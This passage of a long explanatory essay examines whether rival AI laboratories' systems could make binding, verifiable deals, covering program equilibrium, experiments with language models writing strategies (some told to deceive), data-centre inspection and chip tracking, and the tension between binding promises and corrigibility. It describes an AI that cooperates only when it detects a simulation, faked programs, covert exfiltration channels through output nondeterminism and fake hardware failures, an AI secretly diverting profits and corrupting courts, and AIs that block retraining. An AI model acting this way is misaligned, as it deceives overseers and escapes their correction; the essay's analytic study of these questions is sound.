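4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can prove it.
5. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, so "A and B" has a proof.
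6. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Step 5 can still feel like a trick. Critch and colleagues explain it with a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The programs can then use the sentence and the fact that it has a proof to prove that both cooperate. Each program is designed to cooperate when it finds such a proof, so both do. This shows that if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. Since that is what the sentence states, this reasoning proves it, and both programs cooperate.

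A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the result to programs that only check proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. With a limit of ten characters, a program can't even prove that "always defect" will defect, because the proof is longer than that. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for that proof.

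The two programs no longer have to match. FairBots can cooperate even if their code is spaced differently or written in different programming languages. But Harrow's program must be able to verify that Linden's will cooperate. If Linden's code is too tangled to verify, Harrow's program won't cooperate, even if Linden's would have. Some randomness is tolerable. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When two of them meet, both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 90% if *q* is 95%.

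FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it would score 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault and offer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. This scores better in a one-off game, but two laboratories trying to calm a rivalry might reasonably prefer FairBot because it does not exploit a harmless opponent.

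### Cooperation by simulation

Harrow's program could also run Linden's program to see what it does. But if Linden's program did the same, each would keep running the other and neither would finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that has a small probability *e* of cooperating without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

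When two of these programs meet, Harrow's usually starts a simulation of Linden's, which usually starts a simulation of Harrow's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance *e* of cooperating at once, so the chain eventually stops. If *e* is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average, counting the real one. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that, and so on back up to the real program. The same happens on Linden's side, so the two programs always cooperate and each laboratory scores 3.

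If Linden submits a program that always defects, Harrow's program cooperates by chance with probability *e*, which gives Linden 4, and otherwise copies the defection, which gives Linden 1. Linden's average is 4*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 3*e*, which is no better than 3 as long as *e* is at most 2/3.

Cheating only some of the time doesn't help either. If Linden's program cooperates with probability *p*, Harrow's cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and Linden's average score is 1 + 3*e* + *p*(2 − 3*e*). When *e* is below 2/3, that score rises with *p* and reaches 3 when Linden always cooperates.

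A smaller *e* protects Harrow better but takes longer to run. With *e* at 0.1, Harrow averages 0.9 against a constant defector, compared with 1 if it also defected. With *e* at 0.01 it averages 0.99, but the chain is 100 programs long on average, which matters if each program is a large AI. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat because it sometimes starts by cooperating and otherwise copies the other side's behaviour from "the last round", although there is only one round.

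According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a program that looks for proofs can also cooperate in equilibrium with one that simulates, so Harrow and Linden would not have to choose the same approach.

### Other stable outcomes, and some surprises

Visible code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If Linden submits a program that always defects, Harrow can do no better than defect too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that this remains true no matter how much the programs can see of each other.

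Some of the other equilibria favour one side. If both programs can see the same coin toss, Harrow could submit a program that proposes terms under which both cooperate on heads and only Linden cooperates on tails. If Linden's program departs from the terms in any way, Harrow's always defects. Accepting gives Harrow an average of 3.5 and Linden 1.5. Refusing gives Linden at most 1, so if Harrow's program is fixed, Linden should accept. Linden could propose the same terms with the roles reversed, but if both submit their own favourite terms, they each get 1. Each side would therefore like to commit first, which can lead to a race.

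*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proves a general result of this kind, which also covers players with secrets. Roughly, any achievable division of the gains can be stable if each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition. Because many different deals can be stable, reading each other's code doesn't settle which one the AIs should make.

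The programs can also behave in ways that surprise the people who write them. Critch and colleagues show that two programs that each cooperate unless they have proof that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, if they can search for long enough. Such a program looks friendlier than FairBot, which defects unless it has proof of cooperation, and it never defects against a program that is going to cooperate. Löb's theorem applies as before, but now a proof of mutual defection would cause mutual defection, so the programs find that proof.

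Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions may be getting along mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal. If they then open their records to each other, a prediction of betrayal could become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution that expects to become transparent should first adopt the more suspicious rule. This is an analogy, since boards of directors don't search for formal proofs, but it would be bad if Harrow's AI discovered this problem halfway through an inspection.

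Critch and colleagues could not determine in 2022 what happens when the suspicious program meets the trusting one, but Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in that system gives another valid proof of the same length. The trusting program is the suspicious one with the two words swapped, so the two must act in opposite ways. No opponent can cheat the suspicious program, so it defects and the trusting one cooperates. The outcomes of some other pairings of equally short programs still depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

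### Neural networks are hard to read

These programs are a few lines long, whereas today's AIs are neural networks, and it is hard to tell from a network's weights what it will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, so it uses simulation instead.

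To simulate Linden's AI, Harrow has to run its weights, though not understand them, and Linden may refuse to hand them over. Simulation also fails if Linden's AI can tell when it is being simulated. An AI that cooperates in simulations and defects otherwise would score 4 against Oesterheld's program every time. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that tests deter bad behaviour only if the AI can't distinguish them from the situations that matter.

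Harrow's AI could settle for an informed guess about what the other AI's code will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, in place of a formal proof. This would handle messier programs but give up FairBot's guarantee against being cheated.

Duclaux and colleagues studied how much a program needs to know about its opponent. They took eight short programs, including the bounded version of FairBot, the trusting program, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program received, instead of its opponent's code, probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. A caution level set how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. A transparency level measured the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed, from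 0 (none) to 1 (all). The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common.

At each caution level, full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs had to be 80% sure and the information reflected their behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information reflected the similarity of their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

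This suggests that an agreement might survive imperfect inspection, but a small loss of visibility near the threshold could end it. The numbers don't carry over to real AIs, because they depend on the eight programs and the scores. Duclaux and colleagues say that much remains to be done to connect their toy programs to large neural networks.

### Language models that write readable programs

An AI whose inner workings nobody can read can still offer some of the benefits of readable code by writing a short program and letting that program make the decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could do this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

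The researchers first checked whether the models could understand such programs. They collected 239 human-written strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Weaker models needed to reason step by step. Mistral Small's score rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when it did.

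Stronger models have come out since and would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the test question was easier than the one Harrow's AI would face, because the opponent always cooperated and did not read anybody's code. An error rate of about one in eight would also be alarming in an agreement about weapons.

In the main experiment, copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 played against each other in runs of ten stages. At each stage, both players wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of a game, after seeing the other's program from the previous stage. The programs could also read each other while they played. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. The other involved collecting coins on a grid, and a player who took the other's coin gained one point while the other lost two. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

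Some players were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. Another language model judged the programs and found that the deceptive players attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. But they did not do much better than their opponents. The honest players lost only a moderate number of points to the others, and every type scored best when playing against an honest one.

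Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate which types would spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were stable, so cooperation depended on where the population started. In the coin game, plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mixture.

It is hard to say how much visible code contributed. The programs relied on reading their opponents' code mostly in the first stage, and after that reacted mainly to past play. The game also lasted ten rounds, so a program could punish cheating in later rounds without reading any code, and many of the successful programs were variants of tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which AIs trained by trial and error could inspect each other and still did not settle on cooperation. The experiments show that language models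 can write strategies that respond to another program's code, which program equilibrium requires, but they don't show that these models would use this skill to make a binding deal between rivals.

### Is the program on show the one that acts?

Suppose Linden's AI writes a program, and Harrow's AI proves that the program will cooperate. Linden's AI could still do something else without ever running the program. Nisan Stiennon raised this objection in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, a speculative post about cryptography and cooperation between AIs. An AI can prove many things about a program it possesses, but the other side also needs proof that the program and the AI are the same agent.

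Stiennon thought a combination of measures could supply this. A *secure enclave*, a protected part of a chip, can certify which software is running inside it. Other measures would make sure the machine starts only approved software, the chip's design is sound and the factory built what the design specified. The promise would then depend on physical facts that somebody has to inspect.

A certificate also covers only the machine that issued it. Linden could run the certified program in one building and an unrestricted copy of its AI in another, and proof about the first would not reveal the second. Tying the promise to something every copy needs would help. If chip suppliers accepted only orders signed by the certified program, an unrestricted copy could not buy chips from them. A similar checkpoint for breaking into Harrow's network is much harder to think of, because a hidden copy could try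 to break in from any computer with an internet connection.

Without this kind of protection, each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but can behave in any way. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes, leaving aside programs chosen at random, are then exactly those of the original game, as if nobody had seen any code. For Harrow and Linden, this means that both accumulate and each scores 1.

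An imperfect check can be enough. Let *d* be the chance that Harrow detects a fake program in time and defects in response. If Linden fakes its program and accumulates, it gets 1 with probability *d* and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3*d*. Honesty gives it 3, which is better when *d* is above one third. If accumulating alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to be above seven ninths. An agreement that works for modest stakes could therefore fail when a decisive advantage comes within reach, even if the inspections are just as reliable.

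### Would AIs coordinate better than people?

People who expect AIs to be good at coordinating base their case partly on future kinds of AI, as well as on today's neural networks. Human organisations have agency costs largely because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop shirking. If AIs could make enforceable promises, those that did would have a large advantage, and developers would have a reason to build more of them. Developers can also try out many more kinds of mind than evolution has produced, and some of those are bound to be better than humans at keeping agreements. An AI might also rewrite itself in a more readable form so that others would trust it.

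Sceptics answer that these advantages also give AIs a reason to cheat, because an AI that gets the benefits of cooperation without cooperating in return does better still. This is why evolution has not made all animals peaceful. Similar training may not help much, because humans resemble one another more than AIs with different designs and goals do, and humans still fight often. AIs with unfamiliar ways of thinking could also find each other harder to predict than people find one another.

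An AI could also be harder to punish than a person, who has a face and an address and can't easily hide from the police. An AI that can copy itself to a computer on the other side of the world could break its word and leave the punishment to whatever it left behind. This seems a strong objection to relying on an AI's reputation, or on threats against the AI itself. The objection is weaker when the penalty falls on a laboratory, since Harrow's buildings, chips and staff can't escape that way. An AI that acts for a principal with a lot to lose may therefore be easier to hold to a bargain than one that acts for itself, as long as the principal still controls it.

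Even if AIs learn to make reliable promises, the ability may arrive too late to be useful. One reader of *Proof of Collusion* expected formal proofs about neural networks to be extremely hard, and thought they would probably come well after the most dangerous period, when humanity had either survived advanced AI or not. The reader also thought that if people could prove such things about neural networks at scale, AI safety would become much easier. If Harrow could prove that Linden's AI would keep a promise, it could probably prove a good deal about its own AI too.

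## What would each side have to reveal, and could it be checked?

Two rivals with perfectly reliable AIs could still fail to reach a deal, because each may misjudge how strong the other is. DiGiovanni and Clifton take this point from the political scientist James Fearon, who examined in 1995 why rational states fight wars that leave both worse off. One of his answers was that states have reasons to misrepresent private information, such as their military strength.

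### Why hidden strength blocks a deal

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a fight with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A can therefore expect 0.6 from fighting and B 0.2, so any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than a fight.

But suppose B thinks A's chance of winning is only 0.4. B then expects 0.5 from fighting, so it offers A at most 0.5. A knows it can expect 0.6 from fighting, so it refuses and they fight.

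The lowest share A will accept is its estimate of its chances minus the damage it would suffer from fighting. The most B will offer is B's estimate of A's chances plus the damage B would suffer. A deal is therefore possible only if A's estimate exceeds B's by no more than the combined damage, which is 0.2 here. Raising B's estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 would be just enough, so B doesn't have to learn the exact truth. The estimates can differ by more if the conflict is more destructive. If each side would suffer damage of 0.2, A would accept 0.5 and B would offer up to 0.6, with B's estimate still at 0.4.

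A could tell B that its chance is 0.7, but a weaker A would say the same, because convincing B would raise B's highest offer from 0.5 to 0.8. B therefore has no reason to believe A without proof, and sometimes A can't prove its strength without losing it. For example, if Harrow's advantage is an unrepaired flaw in Linden's network, proving that the flaw exists would show Linden what to repair.

### How inspection can expose a weakness

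When people can prove what they know, they often reveal their secrets without any special arrangement. The strongest side proves its strength, which makes anyone who stays silent look weaker. The next strongest then has a reason to do the same, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example adapted from earlier work on war to show how it can break down.

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 could let inspectors in to see, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Suppose country 1 would gain 0.2 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 0.3 from an attack on the wrong one. It would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike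 and could gain 0.2 for certain.

Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out even when its army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, country 2 refuses it, and they go to war.

Harrow could be in the same position. If Harrow let Linden count its chips, Linden would also see where the power lines and cooling plant are. If Harrow shared a list of the intrusions it has found, Linden would learn which of its own footholds Harrow has missed. An honest count might also reveal that Harrow is further behind than Linden thought, which would encourage Linden to offer less.

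### Revealing a secret only to a side that will not use it

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure part of the promise. Each side submits a rule, which could be a computer program, that reads the other side's rule and determines whether its own side reveals its secrets and how it acts. Linden's rule might be "Reveal our strength and keep to the agreed terms if Harrow's rule does the same. Otherwise reveal nothing and accumulate." Harrow can then learn Linden's weak point only by submitting a rule that commits it not to attack there.

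Rules like these are the basis of their theorem that many different deals can be stable, and could let the two countries settle on a peaceful split. Secrecy also matters to the punishment, because a side that submits a different rule learns nothing and so must face the penalty without knowing the other's strengths and weaknesses.

The economist Françoise Forges had earlier studied conditional promises without this kind of disclosure. In her setting, a stable deal also had to give nobody a reason to lie about their secrets, which rules out some efficient deals. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that requirement because they assume that players may stay silent about their secrets but can't lie about them. If Harrow and Linden could prove their limits on chips to a mediator, neither could gain by exaggerating.

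The simplest version works only if both sides use exactly the expected rules. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that judges the other program by what it does. Like Oesterheld's program, it sometimes cooperates without checking, which lets a cheat gain something. If the chance of cooperating unchecked is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest score in the game. If it is 10%, the limit rises to about 23%.

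This assumes that each side can prove its private information is true and that each side really runs the rule it submitted. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had these abilities, and they present their result as an ideal to work towards.

### Could anyone hold the secrets safely?

An AI that opens its code for inspection may also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate module, or putting copies of both AIs in a sealed box where they could read each other's full code but could not affect anything outside. The copies would report only what each side's rule allowed, and if one tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. A trusted intermediary, such as the AI auditor that Forethought describes, could do a similar job, but both sides would then have to trust the auditor's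 judgement as well as the security of the box.

The box has to run on some computer, and each rival may distrust any chip that the other could have tampered with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could alter the design or swap a component, and no software update would fix it later.

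Their own design avoids any chip that both sides must trust. If Linden wanted to check Harrow's data centre, it would work roughly like this:

1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. A device that Linden trusts computes a *hash* of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. Only hashes go to Linden.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives Harrow a copy of everything sent to Linden, so Harrow can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
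4. Harrow stores the original traffic. Linden later picks hashes at random, and Harrow must send the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the computation without showing Linden the contents.

The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

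If Harrow misreported one record in every thousand, Linden would need only 3,200 random checks to have about a 96% chance of catching it, however much traffic there was. Cankaya and colleagues leave the separate problem of the reruns to others.

The gateway's designers had simulated it in software when they published the design in 2026, but nobody had yet demonstrated it in hardware. They expected a hardware demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

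The worst leak identified is through the AI's own answers. Reruns don't always reproduce an answer exactly, so the checkers have to tolerate small differences, which can be used to hide data. In the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in less than three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers already do that at scale.

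The gateway can't prevent a secret computation inside the building, but it can make it hard to get the results out. Faked hardware failures could still carry out about a thousand bits a day, which is too little to steal a model but more than enough to leak a password to Linden's network. The design also assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other channel, including radio signals and the power lines.

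By 2026 engineers had a detailed plan for checking a data centre's traffic without reading it. A sealed box in which two AIs compare their military strength would need everything in that plan, and a way to prove that the secrets the AIs bring into it are true.

### How good does the checking have to be?

In the first game between Harrow and Linden, a laboratory gains 1 point by accumulating, whatever the other does. To deter this, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be at least 1. A penalty of 5 needs a 20% chance of detection, and a penalty of 2 needs 50%. With a penalty of 3, the same rule gives the one-in-three chance of catching a fake program.

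Checking for traces of cheating in a monitored data centre looks easy by this standard. About 225 random checks would give a 20% chance of catching a laboratory that misreported one record in a thousand.

False alarms increase the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest laboratory 5% of the time, it also faces an expected penalty of 0.25, so the chance of catching a real cheat has to be at least 25%.

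A cheat can also choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch Linden 96% of the time in a declared data centre but only 10% of the time in a hidden one, Linden will use the hidden one, and the penalty has to be at least 10 points to deter it. If a secret project promised a decisive advantage worth 10 points instead of 1, the penalty would have to be at least 100. Once Linden had that advantage, there might be nobody strong enough to impose the penalty.

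### What there would be to inspect

A full restraint agreement would cover several kinds of power, and some are much easier to check than others.

| What the AIs would limit | What inspectors could examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip sales, buildings, power use | Small hidden sites, chips sold before the agreement |
| Training runs | Code, logs, reruns of declared work | Training disguised as ordinary use, better training data |
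| Copies of weights | Traffic leaving a data centre, copies running on declared chips | A copy stored on a disk |
| Cyber access | Footholds that a side declares or its rival finds | Every other foothold |
| Influence over people | Payments, contracts, official meetings | Private advice and persuasion |

Compute ranks first because chips are physical objects. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is among the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. A stored copy of a model is almost impossible to find, but running many copies takes chips, so a limit on chips also limits how many copies can work at once.

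Cyber access and influence can't be counted the way chips can. If Linden declared and removed three footholds in Harrow's network, Harrow could confirm that those three were gone, but not that there had been no others. An AI that gives a regulator slightly biased advice may leave no evidence that anyone would recognise. A promise by the AIs themselves would add most in these areas, where it would also be hardest to check.

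*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, face severe political challenges.

### What people could check without AI bargainers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty in which people negotiate and oversee the inspections. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while keeping today's AI available.

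The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. *Article VII*, published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for such a halt, lists possible methods. They include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work at an independent facility.

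Several methods are necessary because each has gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether a finer measurement, the electric current that a chip draws, can reveal training hidden in work that its owner has declared as something else. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay, knowing how much computing went into a model reveals little about whether its developer is also doing something covert.

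The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better methods can produce a more capable AI from the same number of chips. Checking compliance with this restriction would be more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes, among other measures, that inspectors read all the code that developers use for training on monitored chips and review the training data. Improvements to the data could still be hard to spot. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code also learns its most valuable secrets, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement risks leaking sensitive information.

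#### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors can monitor only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore split enforcement into three tasks: controlling known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible because a known site can always have its power cut off and few companies can make advanced AI chips.

Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated search of satellite images that found every data centre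 above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, according to the same source, inspectors can't rule out hidden sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sales records help, because researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

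These sizes matter because the MIRI limit is so low. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. If it achieves half that in practice, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two or three days, 1,000 in about three weeks, and 100 in less than eight months. A site too small to stand out on a satellite image could therefore do a banned training run. The draft depends much more on tracing chips than on spotting buildings, and it is weakest at the start, when countries must declare the chips they already own.

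Satellite images are still useful for checking what companies say about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looked at data centres in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis in the United States, and found that activity on the ground didn't always match the announcements.

#### Publishing the secrets instead

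The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes a different approach to secrecy. Its scenario, *Plan A*, published in 2026, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to stop AI from improving itself at a runaway pace, and each regulates its own companies while the other checks that it does. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, about ten years later than it otherwise would have.

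Under Plan A, companies would publish their research methods so that everybody could see what they were doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios in *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Conversations with customers would stay private. Publishing the methods would remove the need to protect research secrets during an inspection, but a leading laboratory would give away much of its lead.

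The case for the plan's feasibility, as made in a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), is that around 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A covert project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. These estimates come from people who want the plan to happen, and even they give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance.

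Plan A also tries to make a breakdown less dangerous. Both countries would keep building data centres during the deal, so they could race much faster than before if it collapsed. The plan would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal began. That would return each side's disagreement point, its position if the deal fails, to roughly where it started, so neither could use the deal to prepare for breaking it.

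Limits on chips would be less useful if somebody discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One reader of the announcement thought this likely and wanted governments to restrict the spread of research. Another replied that most progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power for experiments. A third asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments knew of such a method, since either could use it without the other finding out. Counting chips would not help in that case, so each side would have to rely on the other being afraid to use the method, or on a commitment of a kind AIs might one day be able to make.

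#### Agreeing on the terms

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how anyone would respond to a violation, so deterrence still lacks a penalty. The countries would also have to agree on terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspection doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits, or who may inspect sites linked to the military. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to research and time to catch up, the concessions he thinks Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

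Kokotajlo expects the deal to need hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, and AI bargainers could do much of that work. If the AIs could also reveal secrets conditionally, they could find out whether any terms are acceptable to both governments without either government having to show its limits first. But even if A and B learned the true odds, they would know only that every split between 0.6 and 0.8 is better than fighting, and they would still have to choose one.

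## Can an AI that its principal can overrule make a binding promise?

Suppose the AIs choose a split. On Monday, Harrow's AI promises that Harrow will run no more than 60,000 chips and will stay out of Linden's network, and it intends to keep the promise. On Tuesday, Harrow's directors change their minds and retrain it. The retrained AI doesn't intend to keep the promise, so nobody will. If Linden had foreseen this, it would have treated Monday's promise as a forecast of what the directors would want on Tuesday.

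Harrow could reassure Linden by giving up the power to retrain the AI or switch it off. But then Harrow couldn't correct the AI if it turned out to have a dangerous flaw. An AI can't guarantee its conduct while remaining fully corrigible, because its principal could retrain it or shut it down at any time. Program equilibrium has the same weakness, since retraining is an ordinary, legitimate way to replace one program with another.

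How much the risk of being overruled matters depends on the game. Suppose Harrow's AI would always keep its word unless the directors overruled it. In the trust game, Linden can tolerate almost a 50% chance that they will. In the version where holding back alone is far worse for Linden, it can tolerate less than 10%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Linden gains by breaking the agreement even if it is sure Harrow will keep it, so removing the directors' power to overrule the AI would not help unless the AI also promised to retaliate or somebody else imposed a penalty.

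### AIs that answer to different people

Wei Dai, who proposed the joint successor, raised a version of this problem in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai argued that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people shut down or alter both itself and any successor it creates, could "seemingly" not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or is corrigible in a different way.

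He gave no proof, but the difficulty is easy to see. Each laboratory's AI must leave that laboratory able to retrain any successor. If either laboratory can retrain the joint successor by itself, Harrow can retrain it on the first day to serve Harrow alone, using Linden's assets. If retraining needs the consent of both, neither laboratory has the control that its AI is supposed to preserve. Letting either laboratory turn the successor off, but not alter it, comes closer to a solution, but neither could then repair a fault by itself, and either could leave both without a working AI.

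Dai worried that if AIs that cooperate easily do better than AIs that don't, a safety method that prevents cooperation would put its users at a competitive disadvantage. He said this made him pessimistic about some safety methods.

The replies mostly disputed Dai's premise that AIs will be able to merge. Besides the doubts about separable goals, one reader expected cooperation to improve gradually, as it has for centuries, without a sudden leap that makes laws obsolete. If that is right, a corrigible AI loses less, because its rivals can't merge either. Another reader thought the main obstacle to cooperation was deciding how to split the gains. Dai answered that enforcing deals is usually harder. That makes the problem he raised worse, because enforcement is the part of a deal that an AI is least able to provide when its principal can overrule it.

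### Where the promise can sit

Linden needs something that will still hold after Harrow changes its mind. That could be a promise by Harrow's AI, a promise by Harrow, or a penalty imposed by an outside enforcer.

For Linden to rely on the AI's promise, the AI has to keep to the agreed terms even when Harrow's directors order it not to. If the directors can retrain it, Linden is safe only for as long as the retraining takes. If they can't, Linden is safer, but Harrow may have lost control over much more than chips, because an AI that can block one correction may be able to block others. Harrow would have taken that risk for a promise that covers only one of its AIs, and it could still buy chips through another company or use a second AI that never promised anything.

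Harrow could instead sign a contract and tell its AI to comply. The AI stays fully corrigible. If the directors change their minds, they tell it to stop, and Harrow faces a lawsuit or a loss of reputation. Companies and states already make promises this way, but using AIs gives them new ways to cheat.

In *Law-Following AI 3*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe imagines two firms that agree to split the profits from AGI so that neither has to race. One firm's AI, which aims to maximise the value of the firm's shares, creates a second AI that secretly earns money and posts cheques straight to the shareholders. The money never passes through the first firm, so the other firm has little chance of recovering its share. The AI might also corrupt the courts that would hear the case, and it could do all of this without an order from anyone at the firm.

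O'Keefe's remedy is to add terms to the contract. Both firms would use only advanced AIs that follow the law, let a neutral inspector check them in confidence, and instruct the AIs to treat the agreement as binding on them. Neither firm could use AI in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it, so that neither would have a superhuman lawyer the other lacked. Any ambiguity would count in favour of tighter limits. He thought the result would "probably not be watertight" but would give both firms much more confidence.

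An outside enforcer can penalize Harrow for changing its mind, for example by keeping a deposit. In the prisoner's dilemma between Harrow and Linden, a deposit worth more than 1 point is enough if the enforcer notices every breach. Harrow's AI can stay fully corrigible, because Linden relies on the enforcer instead. But Harrow must not be able to overrule the enforcer, or it would do so when it changed its mind. Something must therefore stay outside Harrow's control, but it can be as limited as a frozen bank account, which is much less dangerous than a powerful AI that nobody can correct.

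### An AI that refuses to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposes that the principal make the promise and the AI help to keep it. States would sign a treaty, and each would deploy AIs that follow its instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. Such an AI would refuse an order whose goal is a breach. If the goal is lawful but the quickest route to it is not, the AI would have to find another route.

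The treaty might forbid attacks on the other side's critical infrastructure or restrict the use of AIs in automating AI research. The proposal is for states, but it also includes the option of companies binding their AIs to a shared code that rules out corporate espionage and sabotage, and Harrow and Linden need something like that code.

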